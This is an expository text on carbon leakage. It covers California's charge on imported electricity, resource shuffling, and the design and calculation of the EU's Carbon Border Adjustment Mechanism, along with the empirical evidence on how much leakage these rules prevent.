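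The published paper, *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018), confirmed that leakage had cancelled some of the reductions. Its estimates imply a leakage rate of about 50%, according to *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022). As in the example above, the share of lost production that moved across the border may have been much higher, because the gas plants were cleaner.

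The main difficulty in studying RGGI is that natural gas became much cheaper in the same years. Cheap gas would have shifted production from coal plants to gas plants even without a carbon price, and Pennsylvania and Ohio had gas plants with room to produce more. Fell and Maniloff controlled for fuel prices, but other researchers have reached different results. Munasib compared the RGGI states with a weighted average of other states. That study found some leakage to neighbouring states and a fall in emissions from coal power, but no fall in the electricity sector's total emissions. Zhou and Huang estimate leakage of between 43% and 85%, and they attribute more of the growth in gas power to cheap gas than to RGGI.

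Chen and colleagues pooled 60 estimates from four American studies of electricity. For coal-fired generation outside the regulated area, the pooled effect was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.09. For other sources, mostly gas, it was 0.39, but the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.83. The data are therefore compatible with no increase in gas generation outside the area, or with an increase twice as large as the central estimate. With so few studies, and large differences between them, the pooled figure can't establish whether gas generation there increased. For all sources together, the effect was 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46). Like the pooled results for goods, these numbers are not leakage rates.

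Even so, Chen and colleagues found that forecasts and measurements come closest to agreeing on electricity. They also cite a reason to doubt that shifting from coal to gas is as harmless as it looks. Daubanes and co-authors put leakage at 42%, but pointed out that the United States exported more coal as its own power stations burned less. Counting the emissions from that coal and from growing gas production worldwide could push leakage above 100%.

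### How California charges imported power

California imports about a third of its electricity, so a cap on power stations inside the state would have left much of the power it uses uncovered. Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015), in *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Policy*, simulated such a cap in a model of the whole economy. With no restrictions on imported power, emissions outside California rose by 45% of the amount they fell inside it.

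California's cap-and-trade programme, which began imposing obligations in January 2013, requires electricity importers to surrender allowances for the emissions from the power they bring in. For years this was the only border carbon adjustment in operation, according to *Designing Border Carbon Adjustments for Enhanced Climate Action*. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the electricity sector* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl, 2019) describes how it works.

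The obligation falls on the "first deliverer", whoever owns the electricity at the first point of delivery in California. This is the power station for electricity generated in the state and the importer, often a utility, for electricity brought in from outside.

The importer then has to establish how much carbon dioxide was emitted to generate the power. The regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), relies on ownership and contracts for this, because nobody can trace the power physically. Electricity spreads through the grid along the paths of least resistance, so power bought from a dam in Oregon doesn't travel from that dam to a customer in Los Angeles.

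Imported power counts as "specified" if the importer owns the plant outside California or has a long-term contract with it, or if the plant's owner has registered it with CARB. The importer then uses that plant's own emission rate. Some large suppliers with many plants get one average rate for their whole system. Two of them, the Bonneville Power Administration and the Canadian company Powerex, sell mostly hydropower, so their rates are low.

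All other imports, about 26% of the total between 2013 and 2016, are "unspecified". They include power that a utility buys on the wholesale market without knowing which plant produced it. CARB assigns them a default rate of 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about what a fairly clean gas plant emits, because it expected such a plant to supply the extra power when western demand rises.

Finally, the importer multiplies the rate by the amount of power and surrenders that many allowances. For 100 MWh from a coal plant that emits one tonne per MWh, it needs 100 allowances. For the same amount of unspecified power it needs 42.8, and for hydropower it needs none. At $17 an allowance, roughly the price in 2020, these cost $1,700, $728 and nothing.

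### Resource shuffling

These differences give importers a reason to buy cleaner power, which is the purpose of the charge. But importers can buy cleaner power without anyone producing more of it. Suppose a coal plant and a dam outside California each produce 100 MWh. A California utility buys the coal plant's power, and a utility in a neighbouring state with no carbon price buys the dam's. The two utilities then swap contracts.

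| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| California buys from | Coal plant | Dam |
| The neighbouring state buys from | Dam | Coal plant |
| Emissions California charges for (tonnes) | 100 | 0 |
| Emissions from both plants (tonnes) | 100 | 100 |

Both plants run as before, and the same current flows through the same wires, but California records a cut of 100 tonnes and its utility saves $1,700. The utility can offer the neighbouring utility part of that saving in return for the dam's power, so both utilities gain from the swap. This is called resource shuffling, and importers could do the same with steel or aluminium under the EU's border charge.

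The leakage rate in the example is 100%, because the emissions that left California's accounts all reappeared in its neighbour's. To measure this, researchers compare two changes:

leakage rate = 1 − (fall in emissions across the western grid / fall in emissions California charges for)

Here the first fall is zero and the second is 100 tonnes, so the result is 1, or 100%.

The default rate allows a variant that Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl call laundering. The owner of the coal plant sells into the wholesale market, and a California importer buys the power there as unspecified. The importer then surrenders 42.8 allowances instead of 100 for the same coal power. Unlike shuffling, laundering works without a supply of clean power outside the state to swap for, as long as nobody records where the power came from.

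### The ban

California's rules prohibit resource shuffling, which they define as "any plan, scheme, or artifice" by a first deliverer to substitute lower-emission deliveries for higher-emission ones to reduce its obligation. But a utility may have good reasons to make the same substitution, such as an expired coal contract or a state policy against using coal. The coal plant may then sell its power to someone else and keep running. The utility's purchases look the same whether it meant to cut emissions or only to reduce its obligation.

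CARB responded with a list of "safe harbours", transactions that it would not treat as shuffling. The list was controversial because regulators can't easily foresee every kind of violation. In an early critique, *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*, Cullenward (2014) argued that trading was already consistent with the leakage one would expect from CARB's rule changes.

How much the import charge reduces leakage depends largely on whether the ban on shuffling works. In the simulation by Caron and colleagues, covering imports and preventing shuffling reduced leakage from 45% to 9%, partly because the states that export power to California cut their own emissions. Exporters had to produce cleaner power to sell it to California as clean. If they can redirect the clean power they already have instead, most of this benefit disappears.

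### How much shuffling has there been?

In California's own figures, the emissions for which electricity importers were responsible fell by 42% between 2013 and 2016, from 36.2 million to 21.0 million tonnes. Imports accounted for most of the recorded decline in the state's power-sector emissions in recent years, so it matters how much of the import decline was real.

Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu tried to answer this in two ways. They first simulated the western grid with and without the carbon price, using actual fuel costs, demand and plant capacities. The simulated leakage rate was 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016, so total emissions fell by only 4% and 17% of the reduction that California would have recorded. These figures count only the types of plant that the researchers could also study statistically. With every plant included, the rates were 94% and 110%. In a simulation from before the programme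 began, leakage was 85%, most of it from shuffling.

The simulation assumes that companies compete perfectly, foresee everything and can rearrange contracts at no cost. Real utilities have long-term contracts and legal costs, so they probably shuffle less. These rates are also not directly comparable with the 45% that Caron and colleagues estimated for a programme without an import charge. Once the state charges for imports, its recorded reductions include some that exist only on paper, which raise the calculated leakage rate without adding to emissions.

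For the second method, the researchers compared western coal and gas plants with similar plants on the separate eastern and Texan grids, before and after 2013. They matched plants by how heavily each ran at different times of day. California's gas plants ran less after the carbon price began, and coal plants in some other western states ran more. Lo Prete and colleagues used these changes to calculate leakage of between 41% and 218% in 2013, and between 17% and 177% in 2016.

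Even the lower ends of these ranges are weaker evidence than they look. The calculation includes only the seasons and times of day when output changed in the direction expected from leakage, so a result near zero was unlikely from the start. It also uses the simulation's estimate of the change in import emissions, so the two methods are not fully independent.

The timing is also a problem, because California's gas plants cut back mainly during the day, while coal plants elsewhere increased output mainly in the evening. The grid could store very little electricity in those years, so evening coal power can't have replaced midday gas power. Solar farms, which California was building rapidly, are a more likely cause of the daytime fall in gas generation. The San Onofre nuclear plant in southern California had also stopped running in 2012, which changed the demand for power from other plants just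 before the carbon price began. An earlier version of the research, by Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl, gave a single leakage rate of about 70%, but the later ranges better reflect what the data can support.

Fowlie and Burtraw (2022) reach a similar judgement in *Leakage Chapter Outline*, a draft for the state's advisory committee on the carbon market. They write that simulations show large potential for shuffling and that the observed pattern of emissions is generally consistent with some shuffling. How much has occurred is unknown. Allowance prices stayed near the auction minimum until 2016, which also fits with importers avoiding part of their obligation, but other climate policies could have reduced demand for allowances too.

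### A uniform rate

One remedy is to stop importers from claiming that their power is cleaner than average. If California charged every imported megawatt-hour at 0.428 tonnes, the utility in the example would owe 42.8 allowances both before and after the swap, so it would gain nothing. Laundering would become pointless too. In two separate simulations that Fowlie and Burtraw review, a uniform rate limited shuffling and reduced leakage more effectively than the current rules.

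Under a single rate for all out-of-state power, a wind farm in Wyoming would pay the same charge as a coal plant, so the charge would no longer reward outside producers for being clean. Fowlie and Burtraw also warn that a single rate might violate the dormant commerce clause, a US constitutional doctrine that restricts states from discriminating against commerce with other states.

California has kept both its plant-specific rates and its default rate. When CARB proposed changes to its reporting rules in January 2026, its staff explained why they were not updating the default. In its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (2026), the SCPPA, a group of public utilities in southern California, asked them to reconsider.

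### Retiring allowances to make up for leakage

CARB has gone further in the real-time market run by California's grid operator, CAISO, where utilities across the West buy and sell power at short notice. When power flows into California, the market's software attributes it to specific plants outside the state. According to CAISO (2025), the software selects them from plants whose owners have volunteered to sell into California and have added the cost of carbon allowances to their offers.

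A dam needs no allowances, so its owner can offer its power cheaply. The software may therefore assign the dam's output to California even if the dam would have run anyway. The dam's usual customers still need power, so a gas plant generates more to supply them. California's demand has caused the gas plant's extra emissions, but no importer surrenders allowances for them. Because the software causes this shuffling, there is no scheme or artifice for the state to prohibit.

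In 2015 CARB concluded that the market was causing leakage in this way. It now calculates the uncounted emissions every year and cancels one allowance for each tonne. If the cap is binding, each cancelled allowance forces someone in California to emit a tonne less, which makes up for the uncounted tonne elsewhere.

CARB's *EIM Outstanding Emissions* (2025) puts the uncounted emissions at 527,460 tonnes in 2016, a peak of 1,283,597 tonnes in 2021 and 1,067,067 tonnes in 2024. The 2016 figure equals about 2.5% of the import emissions California charged for that year. It covers only the real-time market, so it leaves out any shuffling of long-term contracts and can't serve as an estimate of the total.

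Until March 2019, CARB retired allowances that had gone unsold at auction for more than two years. This may have had little immediate effect, since nobody had bought them. Since April 2019 it has taken the allowances it retires from the free allowances of utilities that buy through the market. Private utilities have to auction their free allowances and pass the proceeds to their customers, so those customers now bear much of the cost.

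Fowlie and Burtraw recommended extending this method to a planned western day-ahead power market, which they expected to be larger and to cause more leakage. They saw few legal risks in the extension, because the state adjusts its own cap and treats no outside producer differently. CARB adopted rules for the extension on May 29, 2026, and asked for them to take effect by September 1 (CARB, *Request for an Early Effective Date*, 2026). The wider programme, now called Cap-and-Invest, will run until 2045, and importers remain liable for the emissions from the power they bring in (CARB, *Updated Informative Digest*).

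## The EU carbon border charge: how an import is charged

California's carbon charge on imports covers only electricity. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers six groups of goods: iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. EU importers pay roughly what a European producer would pay for the same emissions under the EU ETS. From 2023 to 2025 they only had to report the emissions. For goods imported since January 1, 2026, they also have to buy certificates, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide that remains after certain deductions.

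Suppose a German company orders 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled steel from a mill in Turkey, and the ship docks in Hamburg in February 2026. The mill has a blast furnace and emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, like the mill in the earlier examples. The company pays the mill for the steel as usual, but it can't pay the carbon charge until 2027.

### Who owes the charge

The importer is liable for the charge, not the Turkish mill. Importers are exempt if they bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, according to ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, so a workshop that buys a few crates of foreign steel fittings avoids both the charge and the paperwork.

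Under the 2025 amendment, published by the Council of the EU, an importer that exceeds the threshold owes certificates for everything it imported that year. A company that imports 49 tonnes pays nothing, while one that imports 51 tonnes pays for all 51. The law treats electricity and hydrogen separately because their quantities and trade patterns differ so much from those of the other goods.

Because it imports 1,000 tonnes, the German company has to become an "authorised CBAM declarant". This status gives it access to the CBAM Registry, the EU database through which it will buy, hold and surrender certificates.

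### Counting the emissions

The importer next needs the steel's embedded emissions, which are the emissions released in making each tonne. Only the mill can supply this figure. The monitoring rules require the mill to calculate emissions for its whole installation and attribute them to particular production processes. An independent, accredited verifier then checks the result. The National Law Review describes the monitoring rules as closely aligned with those of the EU ETS.

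The total includes emissions from making precursors, which are inputs that CBAM also covers. If the Turkish mill buys pig iron from another plant, the emissions from making that iron count too. Cement and fertiliser makers include emissions from generating the electricity they use, but steel and aluminium makers don't, according to the Luxembourg government's guide *CBAM certificates and price*.

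If the mill provides no verified figure, the importer must use a default value, which the European Commission sets for each product and country. The Commission based these values on reports from the transitional period and on existing databases, assuming the most common production route in each country. It corrected them in July 2026, according to its *CBAM legislation and guidance*. If nobody can establish where a precursor came from, the importer must use the value for the country with the highest emissions, according to the regulation's text on the Norwegian site Europalov.

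Most default values also carry a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, which gives importers a reason to ask their suppliers for real data. For fertilisers the mark-up is only 1%, a concession to farming.

The consultancy GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026* (2026) shows how expensive default values can be. For Indian hot-rolled flat steel, the default is 4.280 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, which the mark-up raises to 4.708. An importer owes about €278 for a tonne brought in between July and September 2026. If the mill had verified emissions of only 2.0 tonnes, the importer would owe about €55, a saving of more than €220.

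Under CBAM, a plant's owner gains from withholding its emissions figures only if the plant is dirtier than its country's marked-up default. California's default rate has nearly the opposite effect, because importers of coal power gain from not identifying the source.

### The deduction for free allocation

European steelmakers still receive most of their allowances free. If the German company had to pay for both tonnes, foreign steel would bear a much higher carbon cost than European steel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) states that free allowances and CBAM together must never favour EU goods over imports. It therefore gives importers a deduction that corresponds to the free allowances.

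The deduction is a benchmark multiplied by the share of free allocation that remains, which is 97.5% in 2026. The benchmark reflects the average emissions of the most efficient 10% of European plants. Another factor can reduce the deduction if the EU has to scale back free allowances to stay within its overall cap, but it has no effect in 2026 because it is set at 100%.

For hot-rolled flat steel, the benchmark depends on how the mill makes it.

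| Production route | Benchmark (tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel) | Deduction in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 1.370 | 1.336 |
| Direct reduced iron | 0.481 | 0.469 |
| Scrap in an electric furnace | 0.072 | 0.070 |

Direct reduced iron is made from ore without melting it, often with natural gas. The EU ETS puts it under the same benchmark as blast-furnace iron. If CBAM had done the same, the deduction for gas-based steel would have exceeded its emissions and its importers would have owed nothing, while importers of cleaner, scrap-based steel would still have paid. The Commission avoided this by giving gas-based iron its own, lower benchmark.

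All these benchmarks are estimates, because the final EU ETS benchmarks for 2026–2030 were not available when the Commission adopted the regulation in December 2025. Updated benchmarks should apply to goods imported from January 1, 2027.

### The bill

The number of certificates is:

certificates = tonnes × (embedded emissions − remaining share of free allocation × benchmark) − deduction for carbon price paid

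The result can't go below zero. If the Turkish mill has paid no carbon price at home, the German company needs:

1,000 × (2.0 − 0.975 × 1.370) = 664 certificates

The calculation here uses the standard figure of 1.370. An importer with verified data instead adds up separate benchmarks for the steps of production, starting with the iron, but for a typical blast-furnace mill the total should be about the same.

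The price of a certificate follows the price of EU allowances. For 2026, the European Commission sets it at the average price at EU ETS auctions over each quarter, giving more weight to larger auctions. That price applies to goods imported in the quarter, whenever the importer buys the certificates. The first-quarter price was €75.36, according to the Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. The German company therefore owes about €50,000, or €50 per tonne of steel. A European mill with the same emissions receives roughly 1.336 free allowances per tonne of steel and has to cover the other 0.664, so its cost is about the same.

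The second-quarter price was almost unchanged at €75.28, but the third-quarter price rose to €82.32, as GreenSutra reports. The charge on a shipment that arrived in August would be about €55 a tonne instead of €50. The Commission will publish the fourth-quarter price on January 4, 2027, and will then set a new price each week.

Because the charge tracks the allowance price, it also changes with European politics. The allowance price fell by almost €30 in the first quarter of 2026 after several member states called for a weaker EU ETS to help industry, according to S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026). The fall benefited importers as well as European producers.

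### Why the charge rises until 2034

The EU is withdrawing free allowances from the sectors CBAM covers, and the importer's deduction shrinks at the same rate. The table applies GreenSutra's yearly percentages to two blast-furnace mills, the Turkish one and a cleaner one whose emissions equal the benchmark. It holds the certificate price at €75.36 and the benchmark at 1.370.

| Year | Free allocation remaining | Charge per tonne of steel, mill emitting 2.0 tonnes | Charge per tonne of steel, mill emitting 1.37 tonnes |
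|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €50 | €3 |
| 2027 | 95% | €53 | €5 |
| 2028 | 90% | €58 | €10 |
| 2029 | 77.5% | €71 | €23 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €98 | €50 |
| 2031 | 39% | €110 | €63 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €123 | €76 |
| 2033 | 14% | €136 | €89 |
| 2034 | 0% | €151 | €103 |

The charge on the Turkish steel triples, with the largest increase in 2030. The charge on the cleaner mill's steel rises by a far larger percentage because it starts near zero.

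The charges for the two mills, however, differ by about €47 in every year. The deduction doesn't depend on a mill's own emissions, so a blast-furnace mill that avoids a tonne of carbon dioxide saves its customer €75.36 in 2026, the same as in 2034.

Changing the production route saves less in the early years, because the change moves the mill to a lower benchmark. Suppose the Turkish mill made the switch that cuts emissions most, to melting scrap, and its emissions fell to 0.2 tonnes per tonne of steel. In 2026 the charge would fall from €50 to €10, a saving of €40. In 2034, with free allocation phased out, it would fall from €151 to €15, a saving of €136.

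European mills also lose their free allowances for the steel they export, and CBAM gives them no rebate. The Commission has proposed a temporary fund for industries that still face a risk of leakage, mainly exporters. According to ICAP, the fund would receive 25% of CBAM revenues for 2028 and 2029 and support companies that invest in cutting emissions.

The phase-out is under political pressure. The Commission published a review of the EU ETS on July 17, 2026, and Peter Liese, who leads the European Parliament's work on it, followed with a draft report in September. According to *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), a position paper from the campaign group Sandbag, both would increase free allocation. If lawmakers slowed the phase-out in the sectors CBAM covers, the importer's deduction would also last longer, because the same percentage determines both.

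### A carbon price paid abroad

Turkey has an emissions trading system of its own, and the importer can deduct what the mill has already paid there.

The detailed rules came only in November 2026, in Implementing Regulation 2026/2498. The regulation recognises the systems of Turkey, China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other countries (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Trading systems and carbon taxes, levies and fees can all count.

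A foreign scheme has to be mandatory for producers and apply to goods sold at home as well as to exports. Without the second condition, a government could put a carbon tax on exports alone and collect money that would otherwise go to the EU.

The importer can deduct only the carbon cost the producer actually paid after free allowances, exemptions, reduced tax rates and refunds. Suppose the Turkish mill paid €10 per tonne of steel, or €10,000 for the shipment. The importer converts this sum into certificates at the year's average certificate price. If that average were €80, the importer would deduct 125 certificates and buy the remaining 539 for about €40,600. It would save about €9,400 rather than the full €10,000, because its first-quarter certificates cost less than the average.

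To support the claim, the mill must submit a report with payment records, allowance transactions and details of any compensation, and an independent certifier must confirm it. Importers with verified emissions can instead use a default carbon price that the Commission publishes, and importers who rely on default emissions must use it.

These rules give other governments a financial reason to price carbon. If Turkish mills paid as much for their emissions as European mills do, Turkey would collect the money and the steel would cost the German company no more than before. A European Commission review counted about 80 carbon taxes and trading systems in 95 jurisdictions, but many of them charge far less than the EU or give out many allowances free.

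### From the port to payment

The German company's steel arrived in Germany in February 2026, but certificates don't go on sale until February 2027. The dates below come from *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) and the Commission's price page.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The steel arrives, and the obligation begins |
| April 7, 2026 | The Commission publishes the first-quarter price |
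| February 1, 2027 | Certificates go on sale |
| September 30, 2027 | Deadline to declare 2026 imports and surrender certificates for them |
| October 31, 2027 | Deadline to ask for a refund on surplus certificates |
| November 1, 2027 | The Commission cancels any surplus left from 2026 imports |

In its declaration, the company reports the quantity of its imports, their embedded emissions and the number of certificates it owes. It then surrenders the certificates through the registry. Under the CBAM regulation, an importer that surrenders too few pays the EU ETS penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation.

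For imports from 2027 onwards, companies must buy some of their certificates before the following September. At the end of each quarter, they must hold enough to cover at least half of the embedded emissions in their imports since January. According to GreenSutra, they can estimate these emissions from default values without the mark-up or use the number of certificates they surrendered the year before, and the free-allocation deduction also applies.

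The EU will buy back surplus certificates only up to the number a company had to buy to meet this quarterly requirement. Any others expire after about two years. A company that expects the carbon price to rise can therefore buy early, but it can't build up a permanent stock.

### The agreement of December 2026

CBAM at first covered mostly basic materials. A manufacturer outside the EU could turn steel into a simple component and ship that instead, and the importer would owe nothing. The EU might then lose component manufacturing as well as steel production.

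On December 1, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 downstream products from January 1, 2028. Steel and aluminium make up almost 80% of their content on average. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the tests for choosing them:

- Carbon-related costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost.
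- Imports account for at least 10% of the EU market by volume.
- Making the product causes at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

The first two resemble the carbon-cost and trade criteria that the EU has used to hand out free allowances. The third leaves out products that would create paperwork for little climate benefit. A year earlier, the Commission had proposed adding only about 180 products. The longer list should raise the value of imports that CBAM covers from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

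A machine part may contain metal from several mills, so its emissions will be harder to measure than those of a steel coil. Silva (2026) reports in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* that makers of cars and farm machinery have asked for a gradual start. They fear that importers without verified data will have to use default values that overstate real emissions.

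The agreement also includes an "emergency brake", which Parliament had rejected in September. It allows a temporary exemption from CBAM after a sustained rise in prices. Silva cites Nick Ogilvie of the carbon accounting company CarbonChain, who says import prices would have to stay 62% above their five-year average for six months. A product that had averaged €700 a tonne, for example, would have to stay above €1,134. An exemption could last up to one year in every ten. During that year, European producers would presumably still have to surrender allowances, but without CBAM's protection.

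A separate clause permits temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The Commission would also gain stronger powers against abuse, including the resource shuffling that California has struggled to prevent. The Council and Parliament still have to formally adopt the package and have not yet published the full text.

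### What the design relies on

Except for electricity, the goods that CBAM covers are physical. An importer can weigh a shipment of steel, and a verifier can visit the mill, which released the emissions before the steel arrived. Electricity needs its own method for calculating emissions, and the December agreement would change that method.

The steel also has to pass through customs. Officers there already record each shipment's contents, weight and origin, so the EU did not have to build a new system to detect imports. A separate regulation covers goods taken beyond the ordinary customs border to the continental shelf and exclusive economic zones of member states, where companies build wind farms and drilling platforms.

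Someone within reach of EU law must owe the money. The German company has an address and a bank account in Germany, and it has to remain in good standing to keep importing. This arrangement works badly for online shopping, because the buyer is often a private person who knows nothing about embedded emissions. According to AtmoGreen Studio's *CBAM*, the agreement would make the seller liable from July 2028 for distance sales of covered goods, whatever their value. A small seller with no office in the EU will probably be harder to pursue than a German steel importer.

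The charge also requires something measurable in the product. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a plant emits it, so the EU can use the same unit for Turkish steel and Egyptian cement. Engineers also know roughly how much carbon dioxide a blast furnace or a cement kiln releases, which lets the Commission set plausible default values for producers who supply no data.

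CBAM depends on a domestic carbon price. The Commission bases the price of a certificate on the auctions where European companies buy allowances, and reduces the importer's charge to reflect the allowances those companies receive free. Both steps support its argument that importers pay no more than European producers. If the EU banned blast furnaces instead of charging for their emissions, it would have no carbon price to apply to blast-furnace steel from abroad. It would have to ban that steel too, or set a tariff with no domestic charge to justify the amount.

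## The EU carbon border charge: what it can and cannot prevent

CBAM changes what importers pay, but much carbon leakage does not involve imports into the EU. A European steelmaker can lose a customer in Egypt to a Turkish rival, and cheaper coal can raise emissions in countries that sell nothing to Europe. Economists who model border charges therefore expect them to prevent only part of the leakage.

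### What the models expect

In their regression on modelling studies, Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of border charges separately from that of other protection. The charge alone lowered the forecast leakage rate by 7.85 percentage points, which would reduce the average forecast of 27% to about 19%. Subsidies tied to output lowered the rate by 6.54 points, but few studies included them, and that estimate isn't statistically significant.

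These figures average over many different policies. *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) models the European charge itself, for steel and aluminium. It uses data on output, costs and emissions for almost every steel and aluminium plant in the world. In the model, plants shift their sales between markets as prices change and produce more when profits rise, and buyers purchase 0.93% less when the price rises by 1%.

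The economists then modelled a carbon tax of $100 a tonne in Europe, with and without a border charge. Europe here means the EU, the UK, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

| Effect of the European carbon tax | Without a border charge | With a border charge |
|---|---|---|
| World emissions (million tonnes) | −17.12 | −18.45 |
| European producers' surplus ($ billion) | −23.07 | −22.07 |
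| Cost of cutting one more tonne ($) | 144 | 131 |

The border charge prevented another 1.33 million tonnes of emissions, which made the global reduction about 8% larger. It reduced European producers' $23 billion loss by only $1 billion, because it protects them only in their home market. The paper describes border charges as effective at curbing leakage, but on these numbers the improvement is modest.

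The gain could be larger over time. In those results, producers can change how much they make and where they sell it, but not how cleanly they make it. Clausing and colleagues also simulated a future in which demand and capacity have grown by half. In that simulation, the European policy cut world emissions by 40% more if the tax led companies to build new plants with 10% lower emissions per tonne.

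The European Commission expected that by 2030 the charge would reduce imports by between 4% and 26%, depending on the product, with the smallest fall for aluminium and the largest for fertiliser, according to *Learning from CBAM's transitional phase*, from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank. The effect on trade as a whole is much smaller. Dolphin and Ferrucci estimate in *The EU's CBAM*, a European Central Bank working paper, that the charge adds 0.1% to the value of EU imports, averaged over all goods.

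### What exporters have done so far

Importers started reporting embedded emissions in October 2023. A year later, CER found no change in imports that it could attribute to CBAM. Imports of aluminium and fertiliser were steady, and steel imports were near their earlier level. Trade between EU countries had fallen slightly, although it should have grown if buyers were turning away from foreign suppliers. At that stage, importers only had to report emissions, not pay for them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Brexit had both affected trade far more, and events of that size can easily hide a small effect.

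*Even the Announcement Matters* (Aytun, Berg and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank working paper, compares Turkish manufacturers that had relied heavily on selling the affected goods to the EU with those that had relied on it less, before and after the EU announced the charge. For each standard deviation of extra reliance, a firm's exports of these goods to the EU were 3.2% lower after the announcement, and its exports to other markets were 5.5% higher. Large firms and those with easy access to finance switched markets the most.

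The more exposed firms did not change their prices, and they were less likely than other firms to buy equipment and inputs for greener production. So at least in the short run, they seem to have avoided the charge by finding customers outside the EU. If a mill sells the same steel to Morocco instead of Italy, EU imports fall but emissions don't. The firms did this before anyone owed a payment. However, EU steel quotas affected many of the same exporters and may account for part of the shift.

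*Cross-Border Carbon Pricing, Decarbonization, and Emissions Disclosure* (En and Raney, 2026), a preliminary draft, has a more hopeful result. It covers 2,664 companies in 12 countries outside the EU. After the EU adopted CBAM in 2023, companies that exported goods it covers cut their emissions per dollar of revenue by about 9.8% more than other companies in the same countries and industries. Their total emissions seem to have fallen too.

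This measure covers everything a company makes, so sending its cleanest steel to Europe isn't enough to improve it. But the largest cuts came from companies that were already relatively clean, which gain most from replacing default values with their own figures. CBAM therefore seems to have had the least effect on the companies with the most to cut. Companies that had already published emissions data also made larger cuts, but En and Raney warn that differences in how precisely companies could measure emissions may explain part of that gap.

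The two studies may be compatible. The Turkish study covers purchases of green equipment in one country. En and Raney's measure includes emissions from generating the electricity a company buys, which the company can reduce by changing supplier.

Neither study tests how exporters respond to the charge itself, which has applied for less than a year. Trade data for 2026 will also be hard to interpret. Importers had a reason to stock up in late 2025, which would temporarily reduce imports in early 2026. Steel exporters also face EU tariff quotas, so a fall in their sales could be due to the quotas or the charge.

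### Leakage that the charge misses

CBAM does not protect European producers in export markets. It raises the cost of a Turkish mill's steel in Hamburg but not in Cairo. A European mill pays for its emissions wherever it sells the steel, and it will pay more as free allowances disappear. With no export rebate, a European mill selling in Cairo must either absorb this carbon cost or lose the order.

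The charge may even make exporting harder for European producers. When Europe taxes dirty imports, foreign producers send more of that metal elsewhere, which lowers prices outside Europe in the model by Clausing and colleagues. European exporters then face cheaper competition as well as higher costs. Misch and Wingender's energy-price data suggested that producers may lose sales mainly in foreign markets. If carbon prices work the same way, CBAM protects producers in the European market, where they were losing fewer sales.

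A second gap is finished goods that are not on CBAM's list. European manufacturers will pay more for steel, while foreign competitors can still ship these goods to Europe without a charge. The 417 products that the EU plans to add in 2028 will narrow this gap. The EU chose them partly for their high carbon-related costs, so companies making the products still off the list generally have less reason to move abroad.

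The gap already mattered before this extension. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a Sandbag report for Chinese companies, Neder (2026) calculates that China exported 11.2 million tonnes of CBAM goods to the EU in 2025. The Commission's original, shorter list of 180 extra products would have added 5.9 million tonnes, about half as much again.

Supply chains also weaken the effect. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) models 44 industries in 32 countries, with the remaining countries combined into one. CBAM leads EU importers to switch to cleaner foreign suppliers and to domestic ones. In the model, emissions embodied in EU imports fall by about 5% when indirect imports are included, less than when only direct imports are counted.

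Exporters can also shuffle, sending their cleanest output to Europe and the rest to other customers. CER expects this to be the main response in the short run, with world markets splitting into cleaner and dirtier goods. Neder's figures show how much Chinese companies could save this way. The table gives the yearly charge on their current CBAM exports once CBAM is fully in force in 2034.

| Exports to the EU | CBAM fees | Net cost after higher EU prices |
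|---|---|---|
| Average Chinese emissions | €1,385 million | €935 million |
| Lowest-carbon Chinese output | €303 million | −€147 million |

Net costs are lower than fees because Neder expects EU prices to rise as European producers lose their free allowances. With the cleanest goods, exporters would make a net gain of €147 million.

China would not have to change much to achieve this. It sells the EU 2.5 million tonnes of flat steel that CBAM covers, 0.8% of what it produces. Neder points to the steelmaker Baowu's Zhanjiang plant, which alone can make a million tonnes of iron a year without a blast furnace. Blended with 50% scrap, that iron could supply almost all of these exports.

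Whether this would count as shuffling depends on what Baowu would have done anyway. If European demand leads it to build a plant like this and close a blast furnace, the saving reflects a real cut in emissions. If it would have built the plant regardless, China's customers elsewhere receive more of the blast-furnace steel. Neder writes that some channels for reallocation remain but that the EU is gradually closing them.

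One remedy is to charge each country's producers at their national average. Clausing and colleagues found that this worked as well as charging each plant for its own emissions. Because the charge doesn't vary by plant, clean plants pay too much and dirty ones too little, but exporters also gain less by redirecting their sales. The simulations of a uniform rate for California's electricity imports gave a similar result. CBAM instead lets importers use verified data from a particular mill, which rewards clean producers but makes shuffling worthwhile.

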